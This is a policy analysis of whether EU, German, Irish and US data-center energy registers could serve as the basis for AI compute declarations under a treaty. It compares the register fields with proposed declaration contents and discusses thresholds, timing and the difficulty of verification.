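# Using data-center energy reporting as a basis for AI compute declarations under a treaty

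## What a treaty declaration of AI compute would have to contain

In a compute declaration, a state formally tells its treaty partners, or a body set up by the treaty, what AI computing hardware is on its territory. No treaty in force requires one. Researchers have proposed such declarations because many possible agreements on AI, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a duty to test new models, would depend on knowing where the large machines are. Several governments have begun, for other purposes, to require the data centers that house such machines to report their energy use. The largest of these schemes, a European Union database, covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Whether these reports could support compute declarations depends first on what a declaration has to contain.

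### Hardware and vocabulary

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses servers and their power supply and cooling. Much of their work is ordinary, such as storing files and serving web pages. Training and running large AI models requires AI chips, which are processors that perform many simple multiplications and additions at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and one of them, the H100, is now a common standard for comparison.

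AI chips can share a task only if they exchange results quickly. Engineers therefore join them with data links, called an interconnect, to form a cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats clusters as the computing equipment and data centers as the facilities that host one or more of them. Clusters at the same site may have different owners.

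Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and the size of a job is measured by the total number of FLOP it takes. An H100 chip reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s (9.9 × 10¹⁴) with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so a figure for computing speed means little without the number format. To compare sites with different chips, analysts divide each site's speed by that of one H100 and express the result in H100-equivalents.

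Here, "registering" means that a company files data about its site with its own government, and "declaring" means that a state passes a statement to other states. "Verification", as Baker and colleagues use the term, means checking whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses the word more broadly to include reporting. Completeness is harder to check than correctness because a filing system contains records only of companies that file.

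Recent diplomacy has not created a duty to declare AI compute, so for now the content of a declaration is a matter of proposals. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains in November 2026. It also reported that an American-Chinese mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, which officials had discussed in September, was not yet operational. Days later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as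 Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported.

### What the proposals would have states declare

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, describes ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. It contains no draft declaration, but some of its methods depend on one. According to the paper, for example, customs records point to a violation if they show a surge in imports of high-performance GPUs that far exceeds the known requirements of the declared facilities in the region. That comparison requires a declaration that describes the facilities in enough detail to show how many chips they need.

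*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. It would require each state to bring every "covered chip cluster" into a facility that the state declares to a new International Superintelligence Agency. A set of AI chips is covered if its combined speed exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, hardware that cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second connect their servers, or if they work together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore be covered even if they were not connected. Smaller stocks could stay outside declared facilities as long as nobody pools them, uses them for prohibited training or rotates them among sites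 to defeat monitoring.

Each state would file a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The register would give the location, type, quantity and interconnects of all the AI chips in them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction. The register omits the owner of the chips and the operator of the site, although another article of the draft includes declarations by a cluster's operator among the possible means of verification.

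The drafters call their numbers guesses, but we can check whether the numbers are consistent with each other. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s have a combined speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so at full speed they would need about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to perform that many operations, and real training runs stay well below full speed. An undeclared set of chips just under the sixteen-H100 limit would therefore be a slow way to train a banned model. The numbers fit together less well for post-training, the further training of an existing model, where the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP. At full speed, the same sixteen chips could reach that threshold in 73 days, which is less than the interval between two registers.

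Baker and colleagues focus on much larger machines. They define large-scale computing as the work that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months, and they suggest that a practical threshold might be higher still, in the hundreds of thousands of chips. They avoid tying the definition to a present-day chip because industrial hardware may become consumer hardware in later years. (MIRI's draft deals with the same problem by letting the agency revise the limit.) Under their framework, organisations that own or use this much compute would declare both the ownership and the use, in confidence. A register of individual chips would make verification easier, but Baker and colleagues do not consider it strictly necessary.

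A declaration of use is much more sensitive than a declaration of ownership. It would include model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, which are an AI company's core property. A declaration of ownership contains facts about data centers. An enemy could use these to pick military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. An energy register can help only with the declaration of ownership, which states are more likely to agree to.

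Harack and colleagues give the main argument for a low threshold. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, a developer could stay below any high threshold by dividing the work, and the rules would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. They chose this pessimistic assumption so that their conclusions would hold even in bad conditions, not as a forecast. They also caution that declarations would not be enough by themselves, and that satellite images and intelligence work would have to make it harder for a state to get away with an incomplete one. They judge that rules on data-center computing cannot be verified today but could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

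The disagreement over thresholds matters a good deal for the use of energy data. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a thousand of them would put a site over the European threshold on their own. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts and could be housed in a building that no energy register covers.

### The American precedent

The closest national precedent is US President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required these reports quarterly.

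The rule covered a cluster if its machines were connected, directly or through one another, by data-center networking of more than 300 gigabits per second, and if its theoretical maximum speed exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 101,000 H100-equivalents, some 6,300 times MIRI's limit. The rule did not specify a number format, and if a company counted 8-bit operations, roughly half as many chips would reach the threshold. A parallel duty applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, which a cluster right at the speed threshold would complete in 10⁶ seconds, a little under twelve days, if it ran at full speed. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

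MIRI's draft treats chips in one place as a cluster, whereas the rule did so only if fast links joined them. Under the rule, an owner with two separate networks in a single hall, each just below the speed limit, would have had nothing to report.

Companies would have notified BIS by email each quarter, covering what they planned for the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions, with 30 days for the answers. The topics that these questions had to address all concerned AI models:

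- training activities and the security around them
- the ownership and protection of model weights
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- other information on safety, reliability or national security

BIS could have asked about more, but the only hardware facts the published text specified were those in the order: existence, location and total computing power. The text did not mention chip models, chip counts or the company that runs the site.

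Even a complete set of such reports would have needed reworking before it could feed a treaty declaration. The reporting duty depended on nationality as well as place, and it covered the foreign branches of companies organised under US law. A US company's cluster in Norway would therefore have appeared in the US reports. If Norway also declared the cluster because it was on Norwegian territory, a treaty body that added the two countries' figures would count it twice. Confidentiality would also have been an obstacle. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey the industrial base. The act prohibits disclosure of the answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense, and passing them to a treaty partner would presumably have required such a determination.

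In January 2024, BIS carried out one mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. It also proposed the quarterly duty but appears never to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed the rule as not finalized in mid-November of that year. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. A reporting duty that rests on one president's order is a weak basis for a treaty commitment.

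### Ten fields for a declaration

None of these texts is a complete declaration form. MIRI's draft is the most complete on hardware but omits the people responsible for it. Baker and colleagues add owners and users, and the American rule adds a forward-looking timetable. A usable declaration that combines them and fills the gaps needs about ten fields.

1. The site, with its address, coordinates and an identifier that stays the same from year to year. Inspectors have to know where to go, and analysts need a place to compare with satellite images. Armed forces may refuse to disclose this. Harack and colleagues suggest research into monitored data centers in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed locations.

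2. The operator of the data center. This is the company that controls the doors and the electricity meters, and the one an inspector would have to contact first.

3. The owner of the chips. In a colocation data center the customers install their own equipment, so the owner and the operator are different companies, and the operator may not know exactly which chips are in the racks. Ownership also affects the arithmetic. Baker and colleagues count scattered chips as one cluster only if a single entity controls them.

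4. The model and number of AI chips in each cluster. Any calculation of capacity starts here. These are also the figures that a treaty body could compare with customs and sales records.

5. Serial numbers or other unique identifiers. With counts alone, a state could show inspectors the same chips at two sites. MIRI would require identifiers where they exist and Baker and colleagues would not insist on them, so a modest first treaty could perhaps do without.

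6. The interconnect, meaning which chips belong together and how fast the links between their servers are. Ten thousand chips in one cluster can train a far larger model than the same chips in a hundred unconnected groups, and a bare chip count does not distinguish the two cases.

7. The total computing speed of each cluster, in H100-equivalents and with the number format. In principle this follows from the chip models and counts. A separate entry allows a check on them, and it shows at once whether the cluster exceeds a treaty threshold.

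8. The installed IT power demand and the yearly energy use. MIRI's register does not include power, and the case for adding it is that it offers a cross-check. Wasil and colleagues argue that an accurate measurement of a site's energy permits a reasonable estimate of the FLOP it has performed, though they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. They have in mind grid data obtained through espionage, or measuring devices on the grid. A number that the operator reports about itself is weaker evidence than either.

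9. Dates: when the chips arrived, when the owner plans to add or move some, when any left service, and the day to which the whole statement applies. MIRI's 90-day updates and BIS's six-month outlook both reflect how quickly clusters grow. A yearly snapshot would leave long periods in which chips could come and go without a trace.

10. The main users and the broad type of use, such as training models, running them or work unrelated to AI. Cloud companies rent out their chips, and if a customer breaks a rule, other states will want to know whether the customer or the cloud company is to blame. Baker and colleagues list this question of attribution among the broader problems of verification. Broad categories are enough for a declaration. The weights, data and code behind them would have to pass through the confidential checking technology that the same authors describe.

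A treaty would need much the same declaration form whether its limit were 16 H100-equivalents or 100,000, though the lower limit would require far more declarations.

### Why energy registers come into question

Baker and colleagues considered having a treaty account for power instead of chips, but decided against it because electricity has so many other uses that tracking it would intrude on far more of the economy. Energy registers are still appealing, mainly for administrative reasons. MIRI's draft gives a state 120 days to locate and inventory every covered cluster, and a government with no list of its data centers would spend much of that time finding the buildings. A government with an energy register already has a law that requires operators to report, an identifier for each registered site, and forms and deadlines that operators know. In Europe the duty is set by legislation, so it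 does not lapse when the leader changes, as the American duty did. Adding questions about chips may still be difficult, but it is less work than creating the duty, the list of sites and the filing system from nothing.

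## What the EU database on data centers already collects

Article 12 of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/1791, requires governments to pass national laws that make the owners and operators of data centers publish certain facts about each site. Annex VII lists these facts, which include the owner, the operator and the municipality, along with indicators of energy consumption, power utilisation, temperature settings, waste heat, water and renewable energy. Article 12 also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set up a database whose contents the public can see only in aggregated form. Article 33(3) lets the Commission write the detailed rules for rating the sustainability of data centers.

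The Commission first used that power in March 2024, when it adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364*. The regulation turned Annex VII into a reporting form with definitions, measuring methods and deadlines, and it binds companies directly. The operator must file the report, not the owner. According to the industry association EUDCA, the directive requires operators to publish facts about each site, while the regulation keeps each site's filing confidential, so what the public can learn about a single site depends on national law.

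### The 500-kilowatt threshold

A data center must report to the database if its installed IT power demand is at least 500 kilowatts. The European Commission defines this as the sum of the nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms, so cooling is excluded. AI chips are included as part of the servers, but the total does not show their share. Nominal power is what the equipment is rated to draw, so a server running at half load still counts in full.

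The threshold applies to the whole data center, whoever owns the equipment in it. A customer with sixteen H100s in a five-megawatt colocation data center is therefore inside a registered site, though the chips' 11 kilowatts are only about 0.2 percent of the reported power. The operator of a building with just under 500 kilowatts of equipment does not have to file, though the building could hold several hundred H100s.

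If the installed power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. The regulation does not specify the weights, but time is the natural choice. Suppose a site has 2,000 kilowatts until the end of September and then adds 6,000 kilowatts of AI servers. It ends the year with 8,000 kilowatts but, weighted by month, reports (2,000 × 9 + 8,000 × 3)/12 = 3,500 kilowatts. The average may suit energy statistics, since the new servers ran for only three months. But a treaty body that wants to know what hardware is on a state's territory on 31 December would get less than half of the true figure.

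The regulation also leaves open whether a site that first reaches 500 kilowatts late in the year has to file for that year. It sets no date for checking a site against the threshold, and its averaging rule applies only to the figure the operator reports.

An operator who cannot determine the installed power may instead report the rated IT load, which is the largest IT load that the site's power distribution and cooling can support at the intended level of availability. If a hall built for 20 megawatts is half full of equipment, its rated load is 20 megawatts but its installed demand is only about 10. Operators must state which measure they used, so an analyst can separate the two groups. The fallback probably appeals most to operators of colocation data centers.

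### One report for each data center

A company that runs data centers at several locations has to file a separate report for each one, even if they are all in the same country. A data center can be a single structure or a group of structures. The European Commission calls a facility that houses more than one data center a campus, and the operator of each data center on a campus files separately. These rules are in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how an EU law is interpreted. Neither the recitals nor the articles give criteria for distinguishing a group of buildings that forms one data center from a campus that contains several.

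Where that boundary is drawn can determine whether anyone files. Three neighbouring buildings with 400 kilowatts each are well above the threshold if they count as one data center, but each is below it if they count as three. A large AI cluster that extends over several buildings is a single machine for the purposes of a treaty, but the database could hold several reports about it, and the form has no field to connect them.

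### The description of the site

Under Annex I of the regulation, the operator identifies the site by entering the data center's name and the names and contact details of its owner and operator. "Owner" means the owner of the data center, not of the chips.

The operator reports the data center's location as a Local Administrative Unit code, which usually corresponds to a municipality. The form has no field for a street address or coordinates. The code may be enough to find a large data center in a small town, but in a city with dozens of them, an official would have to use the contact details to ask for the address.

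The operator next reports the type of data center. Besides colocation, the choices are enterprise data centers, which serve only the company that runs them, and co-hosting data centers, where the operator also supplies the servers. The operator then states whether the site is one structure or a group of structures, and gives the year and month it began providing services. This date does not change, so it does not show when a hall built in 2015 received its first AI chips.

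Annex I ends with redundancy, the spare capacity that keeps a site running when something fails. Operators describe it relative to N, the number of components needed in normal conditions. N+1 means one spare, and 2N means a complete second set. The entries cover the electrical supply at three levels and the cooling at two, and none of them is useful for a compute declaration.

### Power, energy and the meters

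Annex II contains the measurements, starting with installed power, total floor area and the floor area of the computer rooms. If the building is used mainly for something else, such as offices, only the computer rooms and their supporting equipment count.

Total energy consumption, in kilowatt-hours, covers all the energy a data center uses in a year, including fuels and cooling. The operator has to measure it where energy enters the data center's system, before the switchgear that switches the site between supplies. Each supply needs its own measuring point, and the operator measures the energy from backup generators separately.

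A special rule applies to sites with a cogeneration plant, which produces both electricity and usable heat. If the plant is inside the data center's own system, the operator measures the fuel that goes into it. The database can therefore include consumption that a record of grid electricity would miss. But a generator loses much of its fuel's energy as heat, so such a site will seem to consume more than a grid-powered site with the same computers.

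The energy consumption of IT equipment is a better starting point for estimating computing than total energy consumption. Operators measure it at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that keep the computers running during a power cut. At sites without these, they can measure it at the power distribution units that feed the equipment, or at another point that they specify. Total energy divided by IT energy gives the power usage effectiveness (PUE). A data center that uses 52 gigawatt-hours in total, including 40 for IT equipment, has a PUE of 1.3.

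The other energy fields have little to do with computing capacity:

- whether the site provides services to the electricity grid, such as shifting its demand away from peak hours, and how much battery capacity it offered for them
- the waste heat that others reused, and its average temperature
- the temperature setting for the air that enters the IT equipment
- cooling degree days, a measure of how much cooling the local climate called for
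- renewable energy, both in total and by source: tradable certificates called guarantees of origin, power purchase agreements, and generation on the site

Annex II also covers water, refrigerants, server and storage capacity, and data traffic, but has no field for a count of AI chips. In the first reporting round, operators could leave out both energy totals if they explained the technical reasons they could not measure them. The regulation did not allow this for installed power, so it is the only power figure that every first report should contain.

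### From the meter to the database

A filing for a colocation data center in a country with its own reporting scheme illustrates who holds which information. Throughout 2026, meters record the site's energy use, which is 52 gigawatt-hours at its supply points and 40 at its uninterruptible power supplies, as above. To calculate the installed power, the operator needs the nominal power of equipment that its customers bought. The regulation lets the operator collect these figures from customers through an anonymous internal system, in which case it may not know which customer supplied which number.

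Early in 2027 the operator adds up the year's figures and files them through the national scheme, which passes the data to the European database. In a country without a national scheme, the operator files directly, either through the database's user interface or through an interface for its own software. The European Commission provides a user manual and a reporter guide. National authorities can check which data centers have filed, and how good the reports are, before the data reach the Commission, according to the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). The operator must keep a record of its measuring points and devices for at least ten years, which would show an inspector where the figure of 40 gigawatt-hours came from.

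The database calculates each data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) and adds the site to the published totals. For each country and for the whole Union, the public can see how many data centers reported, how many fall into each size class, their combined installed power, energy use and water use, and their average efficiency. The database breaks the averages down by type or size only where a group has at least three data centers. Each national government can read the full reports from its territory, and the Commission can read all of them. A European government preparing a compute declaration would therefore already have these records, although it may not be allowed to use them for that purpose.

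### How old the figures are

Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. Servers installed in January 2026 first count in the report due by 15 May 2027, about 16 months later. MIRI's draft treaty would have required at least five updates in that time. The delay is only about five months for servers installed in December, but they barely affect the first report because of the averaging rule.

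If the site in the earlier example added its 6,000 kilowatts of AI servers at the start of October 2026, the May 2027 report would show 3,500 kilowatts. The full 8,000 would first appear in May 2028, more than 19 months after the servers arrived. Servers installed in February and removed in November would never be listed separately. They would raise the yearly average and the energy totals, but a reader couldn't tell whether a large cluster had been used briefly or a smaller one for longer.

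As an exception, the operator of a data center that has been running for less than a year reports only for that period and states how long it was. The figures for a site that opened in October therefore cover three months of actual operation, which makes them easier to interpret than a yearly average that doesn't show an expansion during the year.

### The rating regulation of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission adopted a second regulation, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (C(2026) 3472), under which part of each confidential filing will become public. Some reports call it a proposal because it cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have had two months to examine it. Parliament and the Council may object to the text but cannot amend it,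 according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings and Consults on Minimum Performance* (2026).

The regulation was not yet in force on 9 November 2026, when Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) described the scrutiny as still under way and extendable by two months. Counted from the day of adoption, the scrutiny period ends on 21 November 2026, or on 21 January 2027 if extended. If neither institution objects, the regulation enters into force 20 days after its publication in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, the 2024 rules apply.

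Under the new rules, the database will automatically produce an electronic label for each data center that has filed a report. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027 and will be public. Each label is valid until 15 August of the following year, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek news report on the adopted text. If a government has not confirmed by then that its country's reporting is complete, the old label can stay valid until 31 December at the latest.

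For a treaty, the most important items on the label are those that identify the site. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) lists sixteen items, including the data center's name, type, operator, location, size class and the date it began operating. The rest mostly concern efficiency, such as grades from A to G for PUE and water use. Mondaq's *Regulation establishing common rating scheme for data centres* (2026) compares that draft with the final text and identifies the addition of nuclear energy figures as the main change. The identifying items therefore probably remain in the final text, though the summaries of it focus on energy and water and do not confirm each item.

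If they have, anyone will be able to compile a list of named European data centers and their operators. At present, only governments and the Commission can get this information from the database. Other states could compare the list with a country's declaration and ask about any sites the declaration omits.

The label will be much less useful for estimating capacity. InfoCom notes that it does not give a site's total electricity consumption, and the draft shows power only as a size class. Above the 500-kilowatt threshold there are four classes, with boundaries at 1, 2 and 10 megawatts. The colocation data center in the example might have six megawatts of equipment. Its label would show grade C for its PUE of 1.3 and a size between 2 and 10 megawatts. The top class has no upper limit, so a cluster at the threshold of the proposed American rule, which would need about 71 megawatts for its H100s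 alone, would be in the same class as an 11-megawatt site of ordinary web servers.

The March draft of the European Commission's annexes would make the location data less useful for a treaty. It would replace the municipal code with the code of a NUTS 3 region, a statistical area that normally has between 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants. The change would apply to the confidential filing as well as to the label, so the government's own record would become less precise. The name and contact details would remain, and an official could still ask the operator for the address, but an analyst with satellite images would have a much larger area to search.

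Two other changes could help. The draft adds a field for the operator to name any certification scheme under which an outside party validates its monitoring and reporting. The new rules also move the measurement of IT energy closer to the computers. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), which covers the revised draft of July 2026, describes this as measurement at the level of the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Densely packed AI servers would probably stand out in the records of operators with meters at every rack, but the database would still receive only the total for the whole site.

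Two groups of data centers may join the scheme voluntarily. The first is data centers below 500 kilowatts. Their operators would have a commercial reason to join, since Linklaters expects the label to affect access to green finance and public contracts. Voluntary filing can add small sites to the list but cannot make it complete, because an owner who wanted to conceal a cluster would stay out.

Data centers that have not yet begun to operate may also join. Under the European Commission's March draft, their operators would report the values they expect after two calendar years of operation and enter "DESIGN" in place of a starting date. These values include installed power and energy use, so governments would see planned capacity, which the present form does not cover. Once the site opens, its operator would have to report actual figures from the first year. Plans for AI chips would appear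 only as part of the expected power.

The form may change again. The first review of the rating scheme is due by 31 December 2028, and Linklaters lists partial auditing of the reported data and indicators of IT equipment performance among the options. Separately, the Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centers in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

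### The database compared with a declaration

The database contains much of what a compute declaration would need about the operator and power, but little about the computers themselves. The table below covers the ten fields proposed earlier. The second and third columns refer to the 2024 rules, which still applied in November 2026, and the last column refers to the label in the March 2026 draft.

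| Declaration field | Status | What the database holds | What the draft label shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Site: address, coordinates, lasting identifier | Partly collected | Name and municipal code; no address or coordinates, and no rule that the name stay the same | Name and region |
| 2. Operator of the data center | Collected | Name and contact details | Name |
| 3. Owner of the chips | Absent | Owner of the data center only | Nothing |
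| 4. Model and number of AI chips | Absent | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5. Serial numbers or other identifiers | Absent | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6. Interconnect | Absent | Traffic into and out of the site, but not between chips | Nothing |
| 7. Total computing speed of each cluster | Absent | A capacity score for servers, not in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents | Nothing |
| 8. Installed IT power demand and yearly energy use | Collected | Yearly average of installed power (or rated load), total energy and IT energy, all for the whole site | Size class and PUE grade |
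| 9. Dates of arrival, planned changes and removal; date of the statement | Partly collected | Month in which the site opened and the calendar year covered; no dates for chips | Month in which the site opened and the reporting period |
| 10. Main users and type of use | Absent | Type of data center, which identifies the user only at enterprise sites | Type of data center |

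## National registers and energy surveys

Governments also collect data-center energy figures outside the EU database. Germany has a national register with a lower reporting threshold than the EU's, Ireland's statistics office uses electricity meter data, and the United States is preparing an annual survey. China publishes totals for computing power itself. The usefulness of each source for compute declarations depends on whether it adds facts about hardware, or at least helps officials find unreported sites.

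### Germany's lower threshold

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act took effect on 18 November 2023, about four months before the European Commission adopted its reporting form. The act covers data centers with at least 300 kilowatts of non-redundant nominal connection power, according to *Energieverbrauchseffektivität von 1,2*, Mittelstand Cafe's summary of the rules. This measure includes power for cooling and lighting as well as for the computers, but excludes backup capacity. The EU threshold of 500 kilowatts covers only the IT equipment, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable.

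*Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, illustrates the difference with an example. A site with 200 kilowatts of IT equipment may need another 150 at peak for power supply, lighting and cooling. Its connection power is then at least 350 kilowatts, so the German act applies, although the site is far below the EU threshold. At the same ratio, a site reaches the German threshold of 300 kilowatts with about 171 kilowatts of IT equipment. A more efficient site that needs only 50 kilowatts for everything else reaches it with 250. An efficient operator can therefore install more computers before the act applies, which is reasonable in an energy law but makes the threshold less useful for counting chips.

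If AI chips used all the IT power, 171 to 250 kilowatts would supply roughly 240 to 360 H100s, compared with about 710 at the EU threshold. The German register covers smaller sites than the European one, but its threshold is still far above the sixteen chips in MIRI's draft treaty. Like the EU rules, the act leaves unclear where one data center ends and the next begins, as Bitkom notes.

German operators report broadly what the EU directive lists, and nothing about AI chips. However, the act's definition of an operator of information technology could be useful later. According to Mittelstand Cafe, it includes any tenant who runs at least 50 kilowatts of IT equipment in someone else's data center. Fifty kilowatts is enough for about 70 H100s. German law therefore has a category for colocation customers, whereas the EU form names only the owner and operator of the site.

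The economics ministry first published the register in August 2026. According to *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the register named 319 data centers and listed another 166 without names, together a little under half of the estimated 1,000 required to report. Operators may also publish their data on their own websites or on a notice outside the building, so a site missing from the register has not necessarily broken the law. Spot checks of the missing operators' websites found no further information.

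A treaty partner could start from the 319 named sites without asking the German government for anything. The 166 anonymous entries are useful for statistics, but an inspector can't use them to locate sites.

Germany's national total is also uncertain. The government's data-center strategy puts the country's IT power at about two gigawatts, according to the same article. Mittelstand Cafe cites a study by the Borderstep Institute, a research organisation, that puts it at 2.98 gigawatts for 2025. The study includes smaller IT installations, which may explain much of the difference, but nearly a gigawatt could power more than a dozen clusters at the threshold of the proposed American rule. The strategy also sets a target of quadrupling the country's AI capacity by 2030, but the register has no field that officials could use to measure progress toward it.

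### A bill to raise the German threshold

*EnefG Amendment Eases Data Center Efficiency Rules* (Langer, 2026) reports that the German cabinet approved an amendment on 24 June 2026 that would raise the threshold to 500 kilowatts of IT power and relax the efficiency limits. The government wants to stop exceeding EU requirements, a practice it calls "gold-plating", according to the Bundestag's *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten* (2026). The Bundestag gave the bill its first reading on 24 September, and the final vote was expected in November, according to the netzpolitik.org article.

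If the bill becomes law, German officials will no longer receive reports from sites with between about 200 and 500 kilowatts of IT equipment. This would hardly matter for a treaty about clusters of 100,000 chips, but for a treaty with a low limit it would remove data on some of the few small sites that any European register covers. German and European figures would become easier to compare because they would share a threshold. The responsible federal office has also announced more random checks, according to cloudmagazin (2026). These checks could improve the remaining reports.

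At a committee hearing on 5 October, Günter Eggers of the German Datacenter Association welcomed ambitious energy efficiency requirements but said they had to be verifiable and within operators' control, according to the Bundestag's summary, *Unterschiedliche Bewertungen der Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). The second condition would be even harder to meet for questions about the chips in colocation data centers.

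The Netherlands kept the EU threshold. Dutch operators file with the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which publishes data on individual named sites. This is more useful to outside analysts than a lower threshold with anonymous entries, because they can compare a site's figures with satellite images or planning documents. But the Dutch reports follow the EU form, so they are no more informative about AI chips.

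### Ireland's electricity meters

Ireland's statistics office obtains its data-center figures without sending companies a questionnaire. Data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours of metered electricity in 2025, or 23 percent of the national total, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year* (2026). Their 2025 use equals an average load of about 875 megawatts.

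The office, known as the CSO, starts with records of metered electricity consumption. These do not classify data centers separately, so statisticians search the customer names for known data-center operators, consult industry reports and the internet, and examine customers with high consumption. They then add up the readings from the meters they identify.

This method is attractive for verification because an owner who files no report still needs electricity, and a large unexplained load may lead an analyst to the site. The H100s in a cluster at the threshold of the proposed American rule would use about 620 gigawatt-hours if they ran all year, which is 8 percent of the consumption of all Ireland's data centers. Sixteen H100s would use about 98 megawatt-hours, too little to stand out among ordinary business customers.

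Metered data also show changes sooner than the EU reports. The CSO's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024* (2025), published on 10 June 2025, gives consumption by quarter, from 290 gigawatt-hours at the start of 2015 to 1,829 at the end of 2024. If an operator adds a large block of servers in October, the electricity they use counts in full toward the fourth-quarter total, whereas the EU database averages it over the year.

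The method can miss data centers. A site with its own gas generators may draw little from the grid, and a data center that shares a connection with a factory may look like part of the factory. Someone could also register a connection under an unfamiliar company name and keep consumption low enough to avoid attention. The meter measures cooling and computing together, and because the CSO does not question the companies, it learns nothing about the PUE, the servers or the owners of the chips.

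The CSO's total would probably be most useful to a treaty as a check on a register. Suppose the Irish sites in the EU database reported a combined 6,000 gigawatt-hours of grid electricity for 2025. The CSO's total would be 1,663 gigawatt-hours higher, equivalent to a constant load of 190 megawatts. Sites below the EU threshold would account for some of the difference. But if explaining the rest the same way required hundreds of small data centers that nobody could name, officials would have good reason to look for large ones that had failed to report.

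The EU's Energy Statistics Regulation (EC No 1099/2008) could allow the same comparison in other member states. A 2022 amendment added data centers as an item in the yearly energy statistics that governments send to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Governments may use surveys, administrative records or estimates for these statistics. A national statistics office could therefore take the energy totals from filings for the EU database and add an estimate for smaller sites.

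This would save work but weaken the check. If both totals come from the same filings, a data center that never filed is missing from both. The comparison is informative only where the statistics office has a separate source, as the CSO does. In either case, Eurostat receives national totals, so it could not supply a list of sites.

### Early American attempts

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, has had trouble listing data centers before. It tried to collect data from 50 of them as part of a survey of commercial buildings. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that reliable statistics would require industry cooperation and a high-quality "frame", the list of all the sites a survey should cover.

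Without such a survey, the main national estimates come from a model. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) multiplies shipments of IT equipment by the yearly electricity use of each kind of device, then adds simulated cooling. It estimates that data centers could account for 11.8 percent of US electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. A treaty body using an energy register would do the reverse, estimating hardware from energy use. This is harder because many different sets of devices could use the same amount of electricity.

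EIA has legal power to question companies that use energy. *Information is Power* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, recounts that Congress created the agency's predecessor to collect information from both energy-producing and energy-consuming firms. In early 2024 EIA used this power to question cryptocurrency miners, whose data centers use specialised chips to perform enormous numbers of calculations to earn digital coins.

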